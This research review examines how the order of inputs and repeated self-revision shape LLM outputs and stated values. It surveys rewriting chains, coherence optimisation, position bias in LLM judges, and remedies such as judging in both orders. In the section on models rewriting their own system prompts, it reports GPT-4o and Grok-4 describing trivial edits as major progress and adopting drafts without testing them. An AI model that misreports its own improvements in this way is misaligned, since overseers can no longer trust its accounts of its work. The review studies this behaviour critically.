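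The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which political bias increased over successive training cycles, even when the researchers controlled for the general loss of quality and diversity known as model collapse. This result concerns values more directly than the translation experiments do, but the bias did not come from the order of the material. Training also changes the model itself, whereas a critique-and-revision loop can leave the model unchanged.

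### Attractors in chains of rewriting

A loop can move a text in a consistent direction even when no one asks the model to judge or improve it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Six models, three tasks, 20 texts and five runs of each combination produced 1,800 chains.

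To estimate where the chains were heading, the researchers fitted a straight line between a property of the original text, such as its positivity, and the same property after 50 rewrites:

final value = I + k × initial value

If the slope k is between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges to I/(1 − k), which they treated as the attractor's position. They defined its strength as 1 − k. In the carry-over model, k would equal ρ⁵⁰, so an attractor strength of 0.5 corresponds to a carry-over of about 98.6% per round. At that rate, the effect of a constant push would eventually grow to more than 70 times its initial size. An attractor that looks moderately strong over 50 rounds may therefore do little to prevent accumulation from one round to the next.

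The pull was stronger when the task gave the model more freedom. It was weakest for rephrasing, intermediate for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing the text. Revising a value statement may be closer to the freer tasks, since the model can change what the statement means. A strong pull would help erase early order effects, but repeated revision would then converge on what the model tends to write, which is not necessarily a better view.

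Toxic language almost vanished within a few rewrites, whatever the starting text. But in the two Llama 3 models, the distribution of positivity split into two peaks. This is the pattern to expect from two attractors, as in the tanh example, although Perez and colleagues did not test whether small changes to a text could send it to a different peak. Their straight-line method can represent only one attractor, so it could place that attractor between the two peaks, where few chains end.

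The results after one rewrite could also be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine rewrites Llama's was much less toxic. Similarly, the critic with the smallest order effect after one round might not have the smallest after many rounds, because carry-over can differ between critics.

Some chains of revisions never settle on a single text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row and found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. In an example about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini's seventh and ninth versions began "In this way" and called the filibuster a safeguard, while the eighth began "In this manner" and called it a protection.

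The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means every version exactly matches the one two steps before. English paraphrases scored between 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Polishing a text, clarifying it and translating it back and forth produced similar patterns. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to reversibility, since a paraphrase can easily turn back into the original sentence. The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between models or drew one of four prompts at random each time. However, the main procedure generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which likely encouraged repetition.

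Two runs can enter the same two-step cycle at different points and then disagree after every round, though neither becomes more extreme. This happens with the kindness and clarity critics, so the final principle depends on which critic went first and on whether the loop stops after an odd or even number of revisions. In the filibuster example, only the wording cycles, and both versions make the same claim.

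Recurring wording may be harder to notice in longer texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reprocess 450 paragraphs 50 times each. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, but individual sentences often did. Similarly, a constitution could look different after every round of revision while a disputed clause kept returning.

The tendency to converge also appears when newer models rewrite computer programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to modify short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whether or not it improved the program. In 71% of the 150 chains of revisions in their main experiment, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 different structures, where programs that differed only in details such as left or right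 in an instruction counted as the same structure. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program produced about 270 different programs and 143 different structures per chain. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

Small changes to the instruction greatly changed how many different programs a chain produced. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 269 on average, while asking for a program that had been "slightly restructured" produced 44. Models differed just as much. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, never returning to an earlier one. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it, but they ran only one chain per model and prompt in that comparison.

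This variety does not show that reasoning would make a revision loop less sensitive to order. A loop that keeps finding new texts may have no attractor for different runs to converge on, and even a loop that repeats a few texts may repeat different ones in each run. The researchers used three starting programs but mainly counted how many programs each chain visited, not whether chains from different starts reached the same ones.

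Errors can also accumulate when each round starts from the previous output instead of the original text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news report, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version Llama 3.1 8B produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

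The rate of loss depended on the language and the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the factual accuracy of news texts fell by an average of 0.004 per round when Llama translated them through French and by 0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, the losses were 0.007 and 0.038. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions reduced the loss. A value-revision loop that passes on only its latest draft has the same weakness, because the critic can't recover a consideration that an earlier draft left out.

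Long chains can end differently by chance, so different end points alone do not show that order mattered. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran pairs of 30-step loops with the same model and prompt. In the main setting, about 35% of pairs ended with clearly different kinds of text through random sampling alone. Whether a passage inserted partway through had a lasting effect depended strongly on how much of its history the loop kept, so a loop's memory is one of the main things that determine whether earlier text keeps affecting later steps.

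### Whether seeking coherence removes the effect of the path

Repeated revision can also improve judgments. People sometimes notice that two of their moral views conflict, revise one, and continue until their views fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a similar process can make language models more accurate without outside feedback. If they are right, repetition might correct arbitrary early judgments instead of building on them.

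Their procedure starts with an answer to every question in a set. At each step, the model answers one randomly chosen question again, with the other questions and their answers as examples in the prompt, and the new answer replaces the old one. Coherence measures how well the answers predict one another. It is the log-probability of the first answer, plus that of the second given the first, and so on through the set.

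By a standard theorem, as the number of steps grows without limit, the chance of finding any particular set of answers becomes proportional to 2^(cχ), where χ is the coherence of the set and c controls how strongly the procedure favours coherent answers. The starting answers do not appear in this formula, so in that sense the end state does not depend on the path.

However, the theorem determines only how often each set of answers occurs, so two runs can still stop at different, equally coherent sets. Increasing c makes the most coherent set more likely, but it can also trap the procedure for a very long time.

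An example in the paper about which sauces people use can be used to calculate how long a run takes to move away from its starting point. About 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and almost everyone else puts it on neither. If each of the four combinations with mayonnaise on only one food has a probability of 0.1%, a run that starts with mayonnaise on both would take about 300 steps on average to reach a state with mayonnaise on neither when c = 1, and about 90,000 when c = 2. If the mixed combinations had zero probability, the run could never get there, and the theorem would not apply. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover speed and that strong optimisation can lock the procedure into a narrow region.

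The argument also depends on the probability rule that order does not matter, which Bessis and colleagues applied to legal evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts are sequences and that models follow the rule only approximately. They expect the problem to be small when the examples are well mixed, and point out that the procedure can still run when the rule fails.

The procedure can run, but the theorem no longer rules out an order effect. If the prompt always lists the examples in the same order, the starting answers may stop affecting the result while the order still biases it towards certain conclusions. The carry-over model behaves the same way under a fixed order, because the initial gap fades while the repeated push remains.

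The claim about accuracy depends on the further assumption that training has given the model a good approximation of how correct answers arise. Even then, the main theorem guarantees only a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases. The assumption is easier to accept for arithmetic than for ethics, where people disagree about the right answers and about whether there are any.

Qiu and colleagues argue that people came to recognise slavery as wrong partly because it conflicted with the principle that everyone has innate rights. This example supports the idea that looking for inconsistencies can lead to moral progress. But a conflict between a practice and a principle does not by itself determine which should change. A revision loop that treated the practice as settled might weaken the principle instead, so the result could depend on which one it revised first. The paper leaves open whether the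 available evidence is enough to identify a single best reflective equilibrium.

In an experiment with school mathematics problems, the procedure improved accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, rose from an average of 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, across 100 runs with 100 questions each. On 200 separate questions, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. This is good evidence that repetition can correct errors, at least when the questions have definite answers.

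When the model based every new answer on the current set, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers, and results varied much more between runs. To stabilize the results, the researchers drew half of the new answers using the initial prompt instead. This reduces carry-over from one round to the next, but it would not remove an order effect already in the initial prompt, because half of the new answers would still come from that prompt.

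### The closest tests of order

No published experiment appears to have varied order across several rounds of self-critique, whether on values or any other subject. The refinement, rewriting and translation experiments show that biases can accumulate and that early differences can fade, but the biases they measured did not come from order. The sizes of ρ and β in a loop that revises values are therefore unknown.

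*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) resembles a test of order in one respect, because it varied the history that a model saw while revising a text. However, it changed what the history contained rather than the order in which the same history was presented. It measured effects on the next revision separately from effects on final success. A test of order would need the same separation, because a change to one revision may disappear by the end of the loop.

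The closest direct test of order covers a single selection step. In *Correction and Corruption* (2026), one model wrote four solutions to each of 200 mathematics problems and another model chose among them. The baseline answer was listed either first or in a shuffled position. The second model was more likely to keep the baseline answer when it came first, especially if it was correct. Whether the usual baseline-first order helped or hurt overall depended on whether the other candidates offered a chance to correct an error.

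In a loop, a critic's preference for whichever draft comes first could change the carry-over. Suppose each revision would move a draft halfway toward the resting stance, and the critic accepts 65% of revisions when the new draft comes first but 35% when the old draft does. With the new draft first, the average carry-over is 0.675, and about 2% of an initial deviation remains after ten rounds. With the old draft first, the average is 0.825, and about 15% remains. Always listing the old draft first would therefore preserve an early order effect for longer, even if the critic had no bias toward silence or reporting.

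## What happens when models rewrite their own statements of values

The loops described so far revised translations, paraphrases, programs and answers to mathematics problems. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports an experiment closer to value revision, in which models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. It covers 54 runs with six models from 2024 and 2025. The experiment did not vary the order of the inputs, so it cannot measure an order effect, but it does show how long such loops last, whether they settle, and how well a model can distinguish an improved version from a merely different one.

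### A loop that begins with an empty prompt

Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model could draft a new prompt and open test conversations in which a copy of itself answered with that draft as its system prompt. It could then discard the draft, adopt it as the next version, or end the run by declaring that no further change was worthwhile. When the model adopted a draft, it also explained to its successor, in a message, what it had changed and why. An early choice could therefore persist through both the prompt and the message.

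The same model wrote the drafts, chose the test questions, answered them and judged the answers. Unlike the translation experiments, the loop had no outside standard of quality.

The models worked under three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. "Happiness" asked for a happier version of the model and "improvement" for a better one, and the model had to decide what "happier" and "better" meant. All three presented stopping as acceptable. Each model had three runs under each instruction, normally limited to 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101.

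### Which models stopped

The table shows how many runs ended because the model chose to stop, and what share of its drafts each model discarded.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
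| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 4% |

The two Claude models stopped in every run, and in 14 of their 18 runs they did so by the third version. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and its longest run was still going at version 101. Models stopped in 15 of 18 freedom runs but only 7 of 18 improvement runs, so asking a model to make something better may itself keep the loop going. With three runs per cell, the intermediate results are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o.

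Models that discarded more drafts generally stopped more often, although Gemini discarded 44% and rarely stopped. Stroganov could not see the hidden instructions that each company may add to its models, so some of the differences may come from those instructions rather than from the models.

A model's decision to stop revising does not show that the prompt had reached an attractor. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped at version 1 in three runs, and another round might have changed the text again. In the carry-over model, stopping early leaves little time for a fixed order to build up a bias, but also little time for an order effect in the first draft to fade.

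### How the prompts changed

In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a prompt of 269 words, expanded it to 371, and then cut instructions and qualifications until the sixth version had eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions, such as to feel glad or to stop without second-guessing itself. One of its prompts reached 2,813 words.

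GPT-4o mostly replaced words in the prompt. In its longest run, the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the 101 versions. In a typical round of its improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words were new. Version 50, which GPT-4o described in its note as a "remarkable evolution", kept the eight-section layout of version 49 but changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

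In its improvement runs, Grok-4 mostly added values to a list that otherwise stayed much the same. One prompt grew from 78 to 212 words as the model added generic civic values such as sustainability and accessibility. In a later round, Grok-4 added only the words "health literacy" and described the revision as "a genuine step forward". A model's own description of a revision is therefore poor evidence of how much the text changed.

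Gemini-3 Pro's happiness runs produced a series of characters. In the first run, the Weaver took pleasure in tying ideas together. The Gardener replaced it on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and cannot grow. Later characters found gardening too much responsibility and resonating with users too heavy. The main characters recurred every four to six versions. The Weaver appeared at versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener at 5, 11, 15 and 20.

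This resembles the two-step paraphrase cycles, except that the theme recurs while most of the wording changes. The result also depends on when the loop ends, since stopping one round earlier would have produced the Weaver instead of the Gardener. Gemini's three happiness runs ended with three different characters. Each new character began as a criticism of the previous one, so the sequence could have continued indefinitely without any version being worse than the one before.

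### Which values lasted

Stroganov had a language model identify the values endorsed in the first and last prompts of each run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. A search of the 134 prompts from the freedom runs found no words associated with domination, manipulation or power-seeking.

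This result depends partly on how broad the categories are. GPT-4o rarely used the words "honest" or "truth", but it met the threshold for honesty because the category included accuracy and transparency. Clarity is also closer to a standard of good writing than to a moral value.

The first version already contained the shared values, so repeated revision only preserved them. The values may come from training. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, from 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

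Other values appeared in some versions and not in others. Stroganov tracked words for four core families of values, which were honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one family present in one version was missing from the next, though it might return later. Six runs produced only one version and could not show such a loss, so the rate was 22 of 48 among the runs that could. A version may also express a value without using the tracked words. Sonnet's eight-word prompt, for instance, does not mention help, but "thinking together" might still express helpfulness.

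The instruction had a larger effect on whether the prompts mentioned the user. Averaged over the models, 99% of versions in the improvement runs did, compared with 31% in the happiness runs. A prompt can therefore still include honesty and curiosity after all mention of the user is gone.

To compare runs, Stroganov recorded which of 14 families of value words each final prompt contained. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each prompt contains eight families and they share six, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. Shuffling the model labels 5,000 times gave "same-model" pairs an average of about 0.49, which varied too little between shuffles for chance to explain the observed 0.59.

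Stroganov interprets this as evidence of attractors, but it is only suggestive, because all 54 runs started from the same empty prompt. The final prompts could be alike because the model writes similar first drafts, not because its revisions converge. A stronger test would start the same model from very different prompts and check whether they become more alike as it revises them.

An overlap of 0.59 also leaves much variation within a model. The overlap ranged from 0.77 for GPT-5.1 to 0.28 for Sonnet. Some of this variation comes from comparing runs with different instructions, but runs with the same instruction differed too. Grok-4 kept its name in two happiness runs. In the third, it renamed itself "Lumen" in the first version and never went back to Grok. The starting prompt and instruction were the same, so the difference most likely came from random sampling. An order effect in a first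 draft might last in the same way, but one run is not enough to tell how often that would happen.

### The blind audit

Stroganov also tested whether the adopted changes improved the models' answers. For each revision in a sample from the improvement runs, he took a question from the model's own tests and generated two new answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each.

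The model judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Stroganov counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times. If the model instead chose the answer in the same position both times, its choice had changed with the order, and Stroganov recorded the pair as indistinguishable. The last column separates revisions of an existing prompt from comparisons between a model's first prompt and no prompt. Gemini-3 Pro is missing because its original version was no longer available.

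| Model | Comparisons | New better | Old better | Flipped with order | Revisions of an existing prompt (new / old / flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

In total, 42 of the 76 verdicts flipped. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record. Its new version won 7 of 10 comparisons, but five of those wins were against having no prompt. Only four comparisons tested whether Opus could improve a prompt it had already written, which is too few to tell. Across all five models, the first self-written prompt beat no prompt in just 9 of 16 comparisons.

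GPT-5.1's old versions beat its new ones 8 to 3, apparently because the longer prompts led to wordier and less concrete answers. The difference could also be chance. Each prompt produced only one answer per question, so a win may reflect a lucky answer instead of a better prompt. Swapping the order does not remove that noise.

All 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons flipped. If the model had chosen at random each time, about half of the pairs would have flipped, and the chance of 20 out of 20 would be about one in a million. Position must therefore have affected the verdicts. (Grok-4's counts, by contrast, are close to the 5, 5 and 10 that random choices would produce on average.)

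Even a slight position bias in GPT-4o could explain the 20 flips if the answers in each pair were nearly tied. The edits to the longest run suggest that many pairs were close, because changing "Innovative" to "Pioneering" is unlikely to alter an answer much. But a judge that always chose the first answer, however bad, would produce the same result. Adding some pairs in which one answer was clearly worse would help distinguish a slight bias from a strong one.

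Even a slight order bias can cause trouble in a loop that judges each pair in only one order. Suppose a critic compares an old and a new draft of the policy on medical confidentiality 20 times. The drafts are always nearly equal, and the critic chooses whichever comes second 90% of the time. The loop accepts about 18 changes if the new draft always comes second, but only about two if it always comes first. If most of the proposed changes weaken confidentiality a little, the first loop would weaken it far more than the second, even though the critic prefers neither silence nor reporting. Accepting a change only if it wins in both orders would prevent most of this drift.

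However, position bias does not explain why GPT-4o kept revising in Stroganov's experiment. In 531 test conversations from its improvement runs, GPT-4o never asked two versions the same question in the same round, and it adopted nearly every draft without a direct comparison. The audit shows only what could go wrong in a loop that does compare drafts.

The models also ignored random variation in their test results. Stroganov searched all 631 notes that models wrote during the improvement runs to evaluate a draft, justify a change or explain why they were stopping. None treated the model's own test as subject to chance, and no model repeated a test on the same version. Grok-4 reused 37 questions in later rounds, which checks whether earlier gains survived rather than how much the answers vary. The Claude models also relied on single conversations when they decided to stop. Without repeated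 tests, a lucky answer or a favourable position can look like an improvement.

### When self-generated principles become fewer

A shrinking list of principles might be a better sign of convergence than a decision to stop. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) reports shrinking lists for three small models that generated their own principles. Unlike Stroganov's loop, this one had an outside target and retrained the model between iterations.

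In each iteration, the model answered a prompt, then received a reference answer and proposed principles, such as "Conciseness and Clarity", that might bring its answer closer to the reference. For each principle, it criticised and rewrote its answer with the reference hidden. A program kept the rewrite whose wording was closest to the reference, if it was closer than the original answer. The researchers trained the model on these examples and repeated the process with new prompts.

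In one variant, Ramji and colleagues also grouped similar principles after each iteration and kept one from each group. By the fourth iteration, the list had shrunk to about half its original size or less. They take this as a sign that the models were converging on a stable set.

The smaller amount of data could explain part of the decline. The first iteration used 50,000 prompts and each later one used 10,000, which gave the model fewer chances to propose new principles. The researchers also set by hand how similar two principles had to be to count as one. They made this rule stricter after the first iteration, which on its own should have lengthened the list, so the rule is a less likely cause of the decline. But the number of principles still depends partly on the researchers' choice of rule. The final list for Llama 3.1 8B has 29 entries, including both "Minimize Unnecessary Information"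 and "Avoid providing unnecessary information".

The share of examples with a previously unseen principle also fell, even without grouping. Some fall is inevitable as any collection grows, because each added principle has more earlier ones it could match.

The models did improve for several iterations when they had a reference to aim at. In the variant without grouping, a separate judge compared each iteration's answers with the previous iteration's. In the third iteration, it preferred the newer answers in 54 to 63% of cases, depending on the model. In the fourth, it preferred them in 61% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B but in 49% and 48% for the other two models, which suggests that those two had stopped improving. GPT-4o had no such external signal in Stroganov's experiment, and its notes continued to report progress.

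Ramji and colleagues did not test whether changing the order of the prompts would produce different principles. The lists from two runs could each shrink by half and still differ.

### Stable words and stable conduct

Keeping the word "honesty" in a prompt does not guarantee honest answers. A prompt's wording and the model's conduct can change separately. In GPT-4o's longest run, the wording changed over 101 versions, but the audit found no reliable difference in answer quality. An order effect on a constitution's text might therefore matter little in practice.

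The reverse can happen too. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that emphasised caution, then replaced it with one that emphasised quick, decisive answers. The agent worked with users who rewarded speed, and it could store what it learned in memory. Tallam then restored the cautious description but kept the memory.

The agent did not return to its earlier behaviour. On five tasks, such as deciding how to handle a suspicious payment, a judge model scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after the change. Restoring the description lowered the score only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)). Two agents with the same self-description can therefore behave differently because of their histories, and comparing their descriptions would miss this path dependence.

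The experiment was small, with one family of models and five tasks, and it had no condition in which the agent met the same users under its original description. The memory may have recorded only that these users wanted quick answers, in which case the temporary change to the self-description mattered less than one would infer from the 68% figure. Either way, researchers who compare two orders of revision should check what the model does afterwards and whether any memory or handover message has survived.

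Giving a model a written statement of its values may also fail to bring its choices in line with them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and used the answers to produce a stated ranking for each model. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Adding a model's stated ranking to its system prompt did not reliably move its choices closer to that ranking. Some small models improved, but many models got worse, including all the Claude models.

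The size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because few clear choices remained. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many preferences are weak or depend on context. Order is most likely to change preferences of these kinds.

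People show a similar gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in everyday situations. The average correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people. However, both this study and the one on dilemmas made models choose from fixed options, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests reveal little about the gap in open-ended conversation.

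Models can also revise their stated values in response to events, but these revisions are no easier to interpret. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters competing for water in a simulated desert. Each character had a list of moral boundaries that it could revise after reflecting on its memories. The characters added 111 boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception, such as a resolution not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". One character revised its identity five times in a single run without completing a trade.

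Ng and colleagues warn that such edits are not evidence of lasting values or changed behaviour. The reflection prompt included each character's original and current profiles and a question about whether the character had changed, which may have encouraged this kind of language. The researchers have not yet tested path dependence but plan to.

Models' stated attitudes predict some of their behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often models tried again when told to send money to various recipients through a tool that always returned an error. Models generally made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a different order of revision changed what a model said it liked, some of its behaviour might change too, but researchers would still need to measure directly how much.

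## How order dependence in a revision loop can be reduced and tested

No single remedy covers every point where order affects a revision loop, and a remedy at one point can make matters worse at another.

### Judging in both orders

The simplest remedy is to show the critic each pair of drafts in both orders and keep the verdict only if it picks the same draft both times, as in Stroganov's blind audit. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule with five models, recording a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers, agreement with human preferences rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but no gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing, agreement fell for every model, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

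Arithmetic explains much of that loss. If one answer is better and the verdict flips with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. A judge that sees only one order therefore gets half of these pairs right on average, while recording a tie is always wrong. If a fifth of verdicts flip, recording those flips as ties lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

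A loop also needs a rule for when the two verdicts disagree. Keeping the old draft prevents drift, but it increases carry-over, so any order effect already in the first draft lasts longer. In the earlier example, the critic accepts 65% of revisions with the new draft first and 35% with the old draft first. If its two verdicts are independent, the new draft wins both only 23% of the time, and about 30% of an initial deviation remains after ten rounds, twice as much as when the old draft always comes first. Tossing a coin after each disagreement would leave only about 6%.

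The rule works best when few verdicts flip. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases when the order of answers was swapped in 1,120 pairs, and Llama 3 8B did so in 76%. Better prompts can help. When Soumik combined the swap with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5% of pairs, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%, from 58.0% with a single plain judgment.

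Letting the critic state its decision in free text prevents a printed list of options from influencing it. It also avoids a measurement problem in some programs, which take the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, before the judge has written anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 pairs for which judges did not open with a verdict. Verdicts taken from the first token changed with the order in 89.7% of these pairs, while verdicts from written answers still changed in 47.5%.

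### Averaging over orders

When a critic gives probabilities or scores, a developer can average them over several orders instead of discarding cases where the verdict changes with the order. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows when averaging cancels position bias exactly. Suppose the log-odds that the critic favours reporting the patient are c + b in one order and c − b in the other, where c is the critic's preference and b is the effect of position. The average is c, however large b is.

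Averaging the probabilities themselves does not have this property. If c = 1 and b = 2, the critic favours reporting with probabilities of 95% and 27%. These average 61%, whereas c = 1 without any push would give 73%, so the average gets the direction right but understates the preference.

The cancellation also depends on each position having the same effect on any principle placed there, and rotations do not cancel the influence of one principle on its neighbour. To address this, AnyJev sorts the options by their text before rotating them, so every initial order produces the same prompts. Sorting makes the result repeatable but does not make it neutral. If a program sorts a constitution alphabetically, a principle could gain or lose influence because someone reworded its opening.

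In the carry-over model, averaging the critic's output over four random orders in each round would leave half as much drift as using one random order per round. This works only if a program can average that output.

### Collecting critiques before revising

If every critic reads the same draft before anyone revises it, no critic responds to another's changes. In the earlier example, the kindness and clarity critics would both read "Tell users the truth". The kindness critic would ask for an exception for unkind truths, the clarity critic would find nothing to delete, and the reviser would add the exception, regardless of which critic ran first.

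In the next round, the clarity critic asks the reviser to delete the vague exception, the kindness critic has no complaint, and the text returns to its original form. Collecting critiques in parallel has removed the effect of the critics' order, but the final text now depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. Requiring every critic to approve the same text before the loop ends would at least expose the conflict, and might lead the reviser to a precise exception that both critics accept.

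Parallel critiques also prevent the conformity that GPT-4.1 showed when it spoke second in a debate, but the reviser still has to read the critiques in some order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested fifteen models on combining many short texts into one judgment and found them broadly not robust to reordering the texts.

### Models that read a list as a set

A more fundamental remedy is to change how the model processes a list, so that the causal mask and position encoding no longer carry information about which item came first. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that does this without further training. PINE lets the items in a list attend to one another in both directions, while the words within each item keep their order. Items still need positions, so PINE first measures how strongly they attend to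 one another without any position information. It then places the most relevant items closest to the one it is processing.

On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, PINE improved overall accuracy for eight of nine models. With Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.4% overall and from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning problems. With two answers, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing, which is no faster than judging both orders. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long.

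Rounding can bring order effects back. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that with 30 documents, PINE's relevance values averaged only about 17 distinct levels, so the original order could decide the ties. Their method uses one fixed sort instead, which took 43% less time with 30 documents. But accuracy depended on the choice of sort. Qwen1.5 4B answered about 45% of questions correctly when the method sorted 30 documents alphabetically and about 51% when it sorted them by relevance to the question.

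In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) gave all items in a set the same starting position, blocked attention between them, and retrained the models. On one set of science questions, a conventionally trained Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% accuracy across orders but got 26.9% of questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version got 65.0% right in every order. It needed higher numerical precision to guarantee the same output in every order, because reordering the items also reorders the computer's additions and can change how they round.

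Blocking attention without retraining the model can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced one such method, Set-Based Prompting, and anticipated some loss of quality. When Yoon and colleagues tried it with Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 31.6%. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found that training a model on prompts in this format significantly improved its accuracy.

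Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared an unordered design with voting over every order. They used three small models that process images and text, and trained the altered models to reproduce the original models' answer probabilities. The table shows results averaged over the three models and eight test settings.

| Method | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Same answer in every order |
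|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| Majority vote over all orders | 63.3% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Unordered design, no training | 63.3% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Unordered design, after training | 66.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |

Voting removed order dependence completely and did not change average accuracy. The unordered design was almost as consistent with one run per question, compared with 2 to 24 for voting, and training then improved its accuracy.

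When a model processes items separately, it cannot use one to interpret another. When Cheng and colleagues blocked attention between an image and a question about it, average accuracy fell by 6.5 to 23.5 points, and allowing attention in both directions recovered some of the loss in five of six cases. Principles may also need attention in both directions, since a critic often has to read the one on confidentiality in light of the one on harm.

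A developer also has to decide which material has no meaningful order. Yoon and colleagues note that the answer "none of the above" makes sense only at the end of a list, and a constitution may contain a clause such as "in all other cases" that likewise depends on what comes before it. These designs require access to a model's internals. Even a perfect design would remove only the effect of the order of items within a prompt, because the second revision would still start from the output of the first.

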